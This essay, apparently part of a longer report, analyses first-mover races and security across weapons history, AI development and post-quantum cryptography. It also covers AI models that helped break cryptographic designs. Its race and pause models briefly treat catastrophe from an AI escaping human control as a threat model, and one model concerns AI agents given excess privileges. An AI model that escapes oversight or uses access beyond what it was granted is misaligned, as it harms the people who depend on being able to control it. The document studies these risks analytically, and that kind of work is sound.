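A state can bring the two dates closer together by withholding part of the payment, as the Pentagon did with unfinished F-35s, or by making the supplier liable for flaws. But liability may not delay release. *Patching the Cloud* models firms that run software on their own servers and firms that install it on customers' machines. In the model, firms that run their own servers bear more of the cost of defects, yet they do best to release earlier, with more defects, and they make larger profits. So a contract needs to cover how quickly the supplier repairs flaws as well as who pays for them.

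### Rivals who cut safety to win

The models so far leave out an opponent racing toward the same goal. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled such a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. They noted that their model could also apply to other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

In the model, each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

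Success is worth 1 to the winning team and 1 − e to each of the others, where e measures enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each one chooses

s = μ / (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams rises because a team's precautions matter only if it wins, which happens one time in n. In a crowded race, each team has less to lose by taking another risk.

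The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues. At that value, the range of possible capability is twice the advantage a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
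| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous in this table and in most versions of the model. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

More surprisingly, knowing everyone's capability never makes the race safer in the model. When every team has this information, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead over the runner-up, so it takes very few in a close race. A team that does not know the race is close has no reason to gamble more than usual.

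*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* disputes how widely this holds. In the original model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. If luck also affects who wins, sharing information can make the race safer, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. This version seems closer to weapons programs because they run into so many unexpected problems.

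The race model only partly fits weapons security. In the model, a disaster hurts everyone, whereas a security flaw mainly hurts the side that fields the weapon and may help its rival. A government that expects to jam or read a rival's hastily built system therefore has less reason to fear coming second. The model also assumes a single, final winner, but a military lead can be brief, as when the Germans began to recover from Window within three days.

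### When a better system is worth using less

Two models from 2026 give reasons for holding AI back that do not depend on altruism. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, considers a firm deciding how widely to use an AI system and how much to spend on protecting it. Its profit is

(θ + q) × α − α²/2 − α/(α + d) × λαθ − d

where α is how widely the firm deploys the AI, d is its spending on security, θ is how capable the AI is and q is how ready the organization is to use it. The first two terms are the value of the AI and the cost of fitting it into the firm. The fraction α/(α + d) is the chance of a breach, which rises with deployment and falls with security spending. The damage from a breach is λαθ, where λ measures how severe the losses are.

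Capability, θ, appears in both the benefit and the damage. Choi assumes that firms give a more capable system access to more data and more power to act, before they have controls that can contain it. If the firm also chooses the best level of security spending, the most profitable level of deployment is

α = θ + q + 1 − 2√(λθ)

as long as λθ is at least 1. With q = 5, this gives the following results.

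| Capability of the AI (θ) | Best deployment with severe losses (λ = 4) | Best deployment with milder losses (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 |

When losses are severe, improving the AI from 1 to 4 makes it sensible to deploy less of it. Deployment recovers only when the AI is productive enough for its value to outweigh the extra danger. With better containment, which lowers λ, each improvement in the AI leads to wider deployment.

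The result depends on the link between capability and access. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74 percent of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed, but says such surveys do not directly establish the link. If a firm gives each system only the access its task requires, the effect weakens or disappears.

An armed force faces a similar problem when a more useful system would also do more damage in enemy hands. In the first section's formula, an improvement that raises b may also raise c. Unlike the firm in the model, an armed force has a rival that gains by deploying first, so it loses more by holding back.

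### Race or pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states deciding whether to pursue artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in nearly all economically relevant work. Each state can either pause, which the model assumes is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap in capability between the states, the advantage of winning, the uncertainty of the technology, and C, the harm from losing control of the AI, measured on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.

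If both states consider the catastrophe bad enough, each does better to pause whatever the other does. If they consider it somewhat less bad, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. In other cases the leader pauses while the weaker state races to overtake it. When the two are nearly equal and fear defeat more than catastrophe, both race.

A simple calculation gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose that a state would certainly win by racing, and that staying out would be safe but worth nothing. Racing is then worthwhile only if

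0.85 − 0.15 × C > 0

or C is less than about 5.7. If the risk of catastrophe were 5 percent instead, the limit would be 19. The case for pausing therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers and acknowledge considerable uncertainty. Two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

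In this model, as in the 2013 one, the catastrophe is assumed to strike both states. That may be right for an AI that escapes human control, but it is wrong for a radio whose messages the enemy can read. A state has no selfish reason to join a pause that would keep its rival from fielding insecure radios.

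## How long military leads have lasted: the Dreadnought, the atomic bomb and adoption research

The value of fielding a weapon first depends heavily on T, the lead time in the first section's formula, and military leads have varied widely in length. Foreign navies needed about three years to put a ship like Britain's HMS *Dreadnought* into service, and the American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. But the United States has led the world in carrier warfare since the Second World War, although Britain invented the aircraft carrier.

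### What an innovation demands

The political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain such differences in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). In his adoption-capacity theory, the spread of an innovation depends on how much money and organizational change it requires. The cost depends on the price of each unit and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. The organizational change is large if an armed force must redefine its main job or if its most respected members, such as an air force's fighter pilots, would lose status.

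If an innovation is cheap and fits existing organizations, rivals copy it quickly and the pioneer has only a short lead. If it is expensive but fits existing organizations, it favors rich states. A cheap but disruptive innovation favors young organizations, which can overtake the established leader. If an innovation is both expensive and disruptive, few rivals adopt it, and whoever masters it can stay ahead for decades.

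| Innovation | Money needed | Organizational change needed | Who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleships | High | Lower than for carriers | Navies that could afford them, including Germany's |
| Aircraft carriers used as mobile airfields | High | High | The United States and Japan first; most navies preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles |
| Nuclear weapons | Very high, then falling | Low | The major powers first; many capable states relied on American protection instead |
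| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Newer groups such as al-Qaeda, but not the Provisional IRA or the Basque group ETA |

The aircraft carrier is an example of a pioneer losing its lead. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, explains that the Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918 but was the world's best at fighting with battleships. Its admirals therefore valued carriers mainly for launching aircraft to spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realized that the aircraft could attack on their own. The Soviet Union later spent decades trying to master carrier warfare and failed.

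Horowitz supports the theory with historical case studies and, for suicide bombing, a statistical analysis of 233 terrorist groups. He used a group's age as a proxy for how hard it would be for the group to change, and found that older groups were less likely to adopt the tactic.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, also political scientists, dispute that result in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). Horowitz calculated age by subtracting a group's founding year from 2006, even if the group had broken up long before. A group that began in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so the apparent effect of age may come from the wars and examples of that period. When the Gillis also accounted for how heavily mechanized each group's enemy was, the effect of age was not statistically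 significant at the usual level in seven of nine models.

Horowitz replied that the important question is whether a group began before or after the tactic first appeared, in 1981. The Gillis accept that organizational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and they found such obstacles in their own study of drones. The dispute therefore doesn't refute the theory, but the evidence for it in armies and navies comes more from a few historical cases than from statistics.

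### Did Britain gain from the Dreadnought?

The Royal Navy commissioned *Dreadnought* in December 1906. Older battleships carried a mix of large and medium guns, but *Dreadnought* had ten large ones, and turbines that made it faster. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, put its firepower at two to three times that of an older battleship. Accounts of its construction time range from about ten to fifteen months. According to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, the builders saved time by using guns and turrets already finished for other ships.

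Many people at the time thought building *Dreadnought* was a terrible mistake. According to Hampshire Prints' *Royal Navy*, a print-seller's history blog, Britain had about three battleships for every German one in 1905. *Dreadnought* made all these ships second-rate, so Germany could start again almost level. Critics blamed Admiral Jackie Fisher, the navy's professional head, for throwing away a lead that Germany could not have overcome quickly.

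When war began in August 1914, the two countries had the following ships of the new kind in service. Battlecruisers carried similar guns but had less armor so they could go faster. Counts differ slightly because several ships were just being finished.

| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleships | 20 | 13 |
| Battlecruisers | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 29 | 17 |

Britain's advantage had therefore shrunk from about 3 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1. By a rough calculation, *Dreadnought* accounts for only part of this decline. If Britain had 45 battleships in 1905 and Germany had 15, and these ships had kept their full value, the same new construction would have left Britain ahead by 74 to 32, or 2.3 to 1. So Germany's building program would have narrowed the gap anyway, and the older ships' loss of value narrowed it further.

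But Britain could not have preserved that value by waiting. The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship* describes the Japanese *Satsuma*, which was laid down in 1905 to carry twelve 12-inch guns but received only four, with smaller guns replacing the rest, because of a shortage of barrels. The US Navy laid down two all-big-gun ships in December 1906 and completed them in early 1910. Had Britain waited, its old fleet would probably still have become second-rate by about then, and it would have been catching up. Britain was therefore better off building first, although it would have preferred that nobody build such a ship.

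Horowitz stresses that newer naval powers such as Germany, though inferior at first, found it easier to catch up because they did not have a large, outdated fleet to replace or abandon.

Germany caught up with Britain in battleship quality within three to five years, despite some poor decisions. It had known about the all-big-gun idea since 1903 but kept working on older designs until late 1905. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its naval program, had also obstructed turbine research. Yet German firms were making modern turbines by 1910 or 1911. Gilli and Gilli report that six inches of armor from the steelmaker Krupp protected a ship about as well as eight inches of British plate. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German shells hit their targets.

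*Dreadnought* gave Britain a head start of a few years, but by 1914 British naval superiority depended on shipyards and money. Britain stayed ahead in numbers because it kept building more ships, while Germany cut its naval budget as war with France and Russia became more likely.

### What the atomic monopoly bought

The United States tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August and remained the only nuclear power until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. The Soviet device was a close copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team at the Los Alamos laboratory, had described the design to Soviet intelligence in detail, and the American physicist Theodore Hall had separately passed on information about it.

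Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build the reactors and plants that produce plutonium, which took most of the four years between the first American and Soviet tests. Better security at Los Alamos might therefore have extended the American monopoly to 1950 or 1951, but probably not much longer.

This was another silent compromise, since American codebreakers identified Fuchs only in 1949, from Soviet messages sent during the war. That September, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, not yet knowing that the Soviets had already tested one. American leaders were thus overestimating T by about four years, partly because they did not know how much the Soviets had stolen.

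The bomb probably hastened Japan's surrender, though historians disagree about how much, because the Soviet Union also declared war on Japan that week. After the war, it reassured Western Europe while the United States sent most of its soldiers home. During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The Soviets did not attack the airlift that supplied the city, but they continued the blockade until May 1949. Nobody knows whether they would have gone further against an opponent without the bomb.

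The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from imposing communist governments on Eastern Europe or building his own bomb. The arsenal was smaller than many people assumed, with about nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948.

The United States had about 170 bombs by the end of 1949, a far larger advantage than Britain ever had in dreadnoughts. But Horowitz points out that even a rudimentary nuclear weapon gives its owner enormous power. One new battleship would barely have troubled the Royal Navy, whereas a few Soviet bombs were enough to make American leaders consider the risk of Soviet retaliation. For weapons like this, a lead in numbers is worth much less than a monopoly, which ends as soon as a rival builds a working weapon.

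### Has copying become harder?

Germany copied *Dreadnought* in a few years, but Gilli and Gilli argue that copying has become much harder because weapons have become so complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, compared with 5.6 million for the F-35. Gilli and Gilli therefore dispute the common assumption that China can copy American weapons as Germany copied *Dreadnought*, especially since it can steal designs by hacking.

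In their account, this complexity means that a copier needs laboratories, machine tools and skilled workers that civilian industry no longer shares with arms makers. On one stealth aircraft, three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch too high spoiled its protection against radar. The complexity also means that the copier lacks knowledge nobody has written down. An experienced engineer may recognize that a part will be hard to make without being able to explain why, and thousands of engineers each know a small piece of the whole.

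Around 2000, the United States could not reproduce Fogbank, a material in its own nuclear warheads, because few records survived and most of the people who had made it were gone. Recovering the process took about ten years and more than $90 million.

Another of their examples is less clear-cut. An American spy ring told the Soviets how the US Navy made quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. The Soviets later bought suitable machines from companies in Japan and Norway, so a state can sometimes buy equipment it cannot build itself.

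The main test is China's J-20 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers had taken about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth aircraft, and China had also obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999. Yet the J-20 took about twenty years to reach service in 2017, roughly as long as the American F-22 it resembled. It was easier to detect from the sides and rear, and its engines were too weak for sustained supersonic flight. The estimated price was $100 million to $120 million, against $143 million for an F-22. (Gilli and Gilli call this a saving of 14 to 20 percent, but their figures imply 16 to 30.)

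The comparison with Germany is weakened by the two countries' different starting points. In 1906 Germany already led the world in parts of the steel and chemical industries, while China in the late 1990s had experience only with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s and 1960s. This may explain some of the difference between three years and twenty, and two cases are too few to separate its effect from that of complexity.

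### China's stealth fighters since 2019

Some readers took the argument to mean that being first now matters more. The Diplomat's *Is China's Path to Military Parity With the US* (2019) suggested that the first mover's advantage might be growing, contrary to what scholars had long believed. *Correspondence* (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, 2019) debated the original article in the journal that had published it. China's progress since then has tested the argument harder.

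Balestrieri's *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters* (2026) reports that by late 2026 open-source trackers estimated China had roughly 500 J-20s in service. The United States built only 187 F-22s, though it has more than 800 F-35s. Defence Security Asia's *China on Track to Deploy 1,000 J-20 Stealth Fighters by 2030* attributes the projection in its title to Justin Bronk, an air power specialist at the British research institute RUSI. In *The evolution of Russian and Chinese air power threats* (2026), Bronk concludes that Chinese air power posed a fundamentally different level of threat to American dominance in 2025 than it had in 2020.

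China has also worked on the J-20's engines, its worst weakness in 2019. A version with Chinese engines appeared in public in 2021. *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S* (Li, 2026) quotes a commentator who says that it can cruise at supersonic speed, but the claim comes from Chinese state media, which have a strong incentive to exaggerate the aircraft's abilities. Frank Kendall, who ran the US Air Force until January 2025, told Altman (2026), in *How China’s Stealth Technology Stacks Up*, that American technology was generally more sophisticated but that China was pursuing very capable aircraft. "They may not be quite as good as us, but I don't know," he added.

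Gilli and Gilli argued that China could not catch up cheaply and quickly, not that it was bound to fail. That holds up fairly well, since China needed two decades and a great deal of money. Their forecast that American superiority would not erode "any time soon" looks weaker. They focused on whether a J-20 was as good as an F-22, and China has since built J-20s in numbers that may matter more than the remaining gap in quality.

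In a follow-up in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), the Gillis argued that a nearly perfect system may not be good enough, because even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. This is a good reason to distrust a hasty copy, but it applies equally to a pioneer that rushes its own design into service.

A lead can be short even when rivals are slow to copy the weapon. Gilli and Gilli acknowledge that countermeasures can be very effective and that some, such as missiles, are comparatively cheap. Nearly all the navies that could not copy American carrier warfare could still buy submarines. The complexity that hinders copying also makes a weapon harder to secure, because each added component can create new vulnerabilities. A modern weapon may therefore have a long T against imitation and a high p, the chance that an enemy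 exploits it.

### A lead in equipment and a lead in using it

According to this research, being first with the hardware has seldom been enough to stay ahead, as the Royal Navy's experience with carriers shows. But a lead can last when an armed force reorganizes itself around the hardware, whether or not it was first to have it.

Railways, rifles and the telegraph were available across Europe by the middle of the nineteenth century. According to Horowitz, Prussia was the first to work out how to use them together to move and concentrate armies quickly. Its rivals then reorganized too, so a lead in organization can also run out. America's lead in carrier warfare has lasted longer because it is so difficult to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating a whole fleet. But China is learning, and Balestrieri reports that its newest carrier has launched a stealth fighter by electromagnetic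 catapult. He also says that Chinese pilots still trail American aircrews.

Fielding a crude system early can be worthwhile if units use it to learn a new way of fighting, as the RAF did with the Dowding system. If they merely add it to their existing routine, a rival who has had an early look at the equipment can copy or counter it before they have learned much.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) apply the same idea to military AI in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, arguing that competition depends more on how broadly a military integrates a capability than on who fields the most advanced system first. Horowitz expected AI to spread quickly if armed forces relied on civilian technology, which would shorten the pioneer's lead. The lead would last longer if the most useful systems came from secret military research or needed computing power that few countries could afford.

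### Danzig on losing control

In *Technology Roulette*, his report for CNAS, Danzig warns of accidents and unforeseen interactions, which can harm a country even while it stays ahead. He draws his evidence from nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks.

As more countries acquire a technology, the number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Ten systems can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Danzig therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He also doubts that keeping a human in charge of each decision will help much, and thinks it will help less as technology advances.

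Danzig wants the United States to keep competing, but he recommends that it spend more of its effort on preparing for accidents and design systems that fail less harmfully and recover more easily. He also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which makes his warning hard to weigh against a definite military advantage. A government that believes it is falling behind will find it easy to ignore such a warning.

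His argument also assumes that rivals nearly always acquire a new technology soon after its inventor. If Gilli and Gilli are right about complex weapons, the leader has more time to make them safe. A one-year delay uses up half of a two-year lead but only a tenth of a ten-year one. A leader with a long lead therefore has less reason to hurry when a weapon is hard to copy and hard to counter.

Where technology does spread quickly, Danzig wants rivals to help one another avoid accidents through shared reporting systems, joint contingency plans and treaties. This would be difficult for the same reason that governments hide security flaws. A rival that read an honest report of why a missile or drone went out of control might learn how to make it happen again.

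## Replacing ciphers before quantum computers arrive, 2015 to 2026

The first state to build a large enough quantum computer could read much of what its rivals now send in cipher, including messages it recorded years earlier. In August 2015 the NSA announced plans to move to ciphers that could withstand such a machine. Nobody is known to have built one yet, and governments still have to decide how fast to switch. Waiting leaves today's secrets open to a future enemy, but if governments hurry, they may adopt a new cipher that turns out to be weaker than the old one.

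### Why a quantum computer threatens public-key encryption

Most encrypted links use two kinds of cipher. A fast one, such as AES, scrambles the message with a key that both sides share. But two computers that have never exchanged a secret must first agree on that key over a line that anyone may be tapping. They do this with public-key encryption, which relies on a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. In RSA, the best-known method, the calculation is multiplying two large prime numbers, and an eavesdropper has to recover the primes from their product.

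In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast way for a quantum computer to do this. Suppose the product is 15. Dividing successive powers of 7 by 15 leaves the remainders

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, ...

which repeat every four steps. Half of four is two, and 7² = 49. The neighbors of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5, so the primes are 3 and 5. A typical RSA product has more than 600 digits, and an ordinary computer cannot find where its remainders start to repeat. A quantum computer can process a vast number of powers together and make the results interfere like waves, so that a measurement gives a strong clue to the length of the cycle.

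Shor's method also works against elliptic-curve encryption, the other common public-key type. According to R Street, a Washington think tank, a quantum computer able to run the method was a largely theoretical concern for most of the time since 1994. Known quantum attacks on AES are far less effective. The NSA's list of approved ciphers, reproduced in conference slides by Stern (2026), therefore keeps the strongest version of AES and replaces the public-key methods.

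### Traffic recorded now and read later

An eavesdropper who cannot read a message today can store it, along with the public-key exchange that preceded it. Once he has a quantum computer, he can recover the shared key from the exchange and decrypt the message. The White House's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), cites this risk as a reason to hurry. In December the NSA stated that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information for this purpose, according to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026). Outsiders cannot check how much adversaries have collected, because copying a signal leaves no trace.

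This compromise goes unnoticed, and switching to a new cipher cannot end it, because the new cipher protects only the messages sent with it and the enemy keeps its copies of the old ones.

A simple inequality, usually credited to the mathematician Michele Mosca, tells a government whether it has left the change too late. It has if

x + y > z

where x is the number of years a secret must last, y is the number of years migration will take and z is the number of years until an enemy has a suitable quantum computer. The last message sent in the old cipher goes out in year y and stays sensitive until year x + y, so the enemy can profit from it for x + y − z years. Here is an invented example in which migration takes 8 years and the machine arrives in 10.

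| Kind of secret | Years it must last (x) | x + y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a patrol | about 0 | 8 | 2 years to spare |
| War plan | 5 | 13 | 3 years too late |
| Design of a submarine | 30 | 38 | 28 years too late |

Migrating overnight would not fully solve the submarine designers' problem, because anything they sent in the past 20 years would still be sensitive when a quantum computer arrived. The patrol's position would no longer be sensitive by the time anyone could decrypt it, which is also why the US Army could trust the M-209 with such messages.

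The most uncertain term in the inequality is z, the time until a quantum computer can break current ciphers. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the White House budget office's instructions to civilian agencies, says only that steady advances may produce such a machine in the coming decade. Whatever the value of z, a government can shorten y, the migration time, for the secrets it must keep longest by moving them first.

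Replacing digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, is usually less urgent. A forger needs a quantum computer while people still trust the signature, so he gains little by recording signatures today. The executive order gives civilian agencies an extra year to replace them. Weapons can be an exception, because the key that checks a software update may be built into hardware that will serve for decades.

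### SIKE and HAWK

The inequality assumes that the new cipher is sound. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, has tried to ensure this through public competitions in which anyone may submit a design or attack one. Several designs have failed, some after experts had studied them for years.

SIKE was a method for agreeing on keys, with attractively small keys of its own. It had been in NIST's competition for more than four years and had just advanced to a fourth round when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack on it in July 2022. The attack used a theorem from 1997 and ran on an ordinary computer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes SIKE as completely broken in an hour on a laptop.

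The failure did little harm because hardly anyone depended on SIKE. NIST had not made it a standard, and when Google and Cloudflare tried it on some web connections in 2019, they always combined it with an elliptic-curve method that the new attack did not affect. If a defense ministry had replaced its old key exchange with SIKE alone in 2020, anyone who had recorded its traffic could have read it from the summer of 2022, whereas breaking the old key exchange would have required a more powerful quantum computer than any that existed.

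HAWK, a signature design, had passed two rounds of review over two years when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on it. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would allow an attack, but they had not settled whether that was possible. One of the model's agents rejected the idea as infeasible, but a second used it to build a working attack.

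The attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. For the smallest size, HAWK-256, it cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸. At a billion steps a second, that would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. HAWK-256 was only a practice target for codebreakers, and the sizes meant for use remained impractical to attack. But restoring their intended strength would have meant doubling the key size, which removed much of HAWK's appeal. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK on 29 July 2026. The cryptographer Matthew Green pointed out in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that nobody had deployed HAWK or adopted it as a standard.

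Both cases support testing before fielding, since the competitions exposed the flaws while they could be fixed at almost no cost. They give less support to simply waiting longer. Four years of scrutiny had not exposed SIKE's flaw, so a buyer who waited three years would still not have known about it. These attackers also published what they found, which an intelligence service would not have done. AI may now make it easy for both attackers and defenders to search for such flaws. It can also help repair ordinary software, but a mathematical flaw may force users to replace the cipher.

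### Doubts about the new standards

The American government has based most of its migration on two standards that NIST completed in 2024, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, in this case in hundreds of dimensions. These problems can be pictured as a set of equations that are all slightly wrong. It is easy to solve 3a + 5b = 21 and 2a + b = 7 and find that a is 2 and b is 3. But nobody knows a practical way to recover the unknowns when there are hundreds of them and every equation contains a small random error.

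To keep the keys short, the designers made the numbers in the equations follow a repeating pattern. Critics had long worried that attackers might exploit this pattern. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, that exploits it in theory.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) is by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers. It explains that as the lattice gets larger, the attacker's work grows much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in actual use, though, the new attack needs vastly more computation than older attacks that are already infeasible. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few.

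The panel expects someone to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will ever matter in practice. It still recommends continuing the migration, because a far smaller quantum computer would break the ciphers now in use. I find this convincing. A new cipher that might fail against a quantum computer is better than an old one that certainly would, provided that the new one also resists attacks by ordinary computers that the old one withstands.

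### Hybrid encryption

A hybrid meets that condition by using both locks. The two computers agree on one secret by an old method, such as elliptic curves, and on another by a new method, such as ML-KEM. They then mix the two secrets to make the key that encrypts the message:

key = F(old secret, new secret)

where F is a scrambling function whose output an attacker cannot predict without knowing both inputs. If the engineers build it properly, he has to break both methods.

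| What the enemy can break | Old method alone | New method alone | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old method | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Only the new method | Safe | Exposed | Safe |
| Both methods | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

This makes early adoption much less risky. A government can start protecting its traffic against future quantum computers without relying entirely on new mathematics. Google and Cloudflare took this approach in their trials of SIKE.

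A hybrid's protection against a bad new cipher may be only temporary. Suppose someone breaks ML-KEM in 2030 and an enemy builds a quantum computer in 2040. The enemy can then read any hybrid traffic it recorded. Those ten years are more than long enough to protect a patrol's position, but not a submarine design. Hybrids therefore help most with secrets that expire before the quantum computer arrives, and long-lived secrets still depend on the new cipher.

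Hybrids also have drawbacks. Engineers have to write and test more code, which gives them more chances to make mistakes, and organizations may have to migrate again when they drop the older algorithm. Vought calls hybrids an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves each civilian agency to weigh the trade-offs.

### Why the agencies disagree

The NSA does not require hybrids for security in national security systems, which handle classified information or are critical to military operations. It has expressed confidence in the new algorithms alone, though it allows hybrids where a technical standard needs them. Germany's information security agency, the BSI, has recommended combining new key-exchange methods with established ones. France's ANSSI has taken a similar position, except for signatures built on hash functions, whose security cryptographers understand better. Britain's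 National Cyber Security Centre is closer to the NSA and treats hybrids as an interim measure.

The NSA has a reasonable case for simplicity. Slides by Stern (2025) list making compliance as easy as possible among the agency's goals. Most troops in Vietnam left NESTOR unused, which suggests that complications can reduce security more than they improve it. The European case is that a mistake in a well-understood combination is less likely, or at least less catastrophic, than an unexpected mathematical attack like the one that broke SIKE.

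The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein criticized the argument for using ML-KEM alone in *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), on the cr.yp.to blog. He was responding to a 29 June claim that no known attack used ML-KEM's structure to outperform general methods at the sizes in use. That claim was still true after Anthropic's November result, but it was less reassuring.

The November result is nevertheless an odd argument for the usual hybrid, because a quantum computer big enough to run the new attack could also easily break the elliptic-curve half. Elliptic curves would help only if someone found a way to break ML-KEM on an ordinary computer, as happened to SIKE. To guard against better quantum attacks, a government would have to combine two quantum-resistant methods based on different mathematics. CIRG encourages such diversity, and NIST has already chosen a backup called HQC that does not use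 lattices, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*.

### American deadlines and progress

National security systems follow the NSA's timetable. The executive order's deadlines of 2030 and 2031 cover the most important civilian systems, though the press often reports that they apply to the whole government.

| Date | National security systems | Civilian systems |
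|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must use quantum-resistant algorithms | |
| 2030 | All equipment should be capable of quantum resistance | Important systems must change how they agree on keys by 31 December |
| 2031 | All systems should be quantum-resistant | Important systems must change their signatures by 31 December |
| 2035 | | Remaining systems should finish |

On 2 December 2026, thirty days before the first of these dates, the NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to replace their ciphers faster. Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency asked them to list where they use public-key encryption and decide what to do about equipment they cannot update. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in use. The three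 bodies did not name the ciphers and saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA left the lattice standards in place.

The Pentagon has shown modest signs of progress. In June it published a quantum strategy with adoption deadlines, which its chief information officer called "a first step", according to Graham (2026), in *Pentagon's quantum strategy ‘a first step’ in preparing for the future*. In November, Williams (2026), in *Unraveling the Pentagon’s quantum problem*, reported that the department was starting by spreading awareness. Executive Gov reports that the department is also looking for commercial encryption software that would need no new hardware, and hopes to have it in place by the end of 2029. The NSA must give the president its first status report on national security systems by 19 December 2026.

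Software will not solve the problem for every radio, satellite or missile. The NSA warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Germany was stuck with tens of thousands of Enigma machines for a similar reason. The Pentagon's slow procurement makes the problem worse, because engineers are already designing weapons that will enter service after the 2031 deadline.

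Vought wants civilian agencies to make ciphers replaceable, for example by letting administrators select them in a settings file instead of writing them into the program. This lowers the retrofit bill, R, for both this broken cipher and the next. But an attacker may be able to trick a device that accepts both an old and a new cipher into using the old one, so its owners must also be able to switch the old one off. A military network can do that only after it has retired or updated every radio that lacks the new cipher.

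## Rapid fielding and rapid countermeasures in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

In Ukraine, a drone's radio settings can be out of date within weeks, whereas replacing a cipher across an army takes years. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, quote the analyst Thomas Withington as saying, "Any advantage you get is temporary." Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have fielded cheap drones with little protection against interference, lost many of them to enemy countermeasures and then changed the design.

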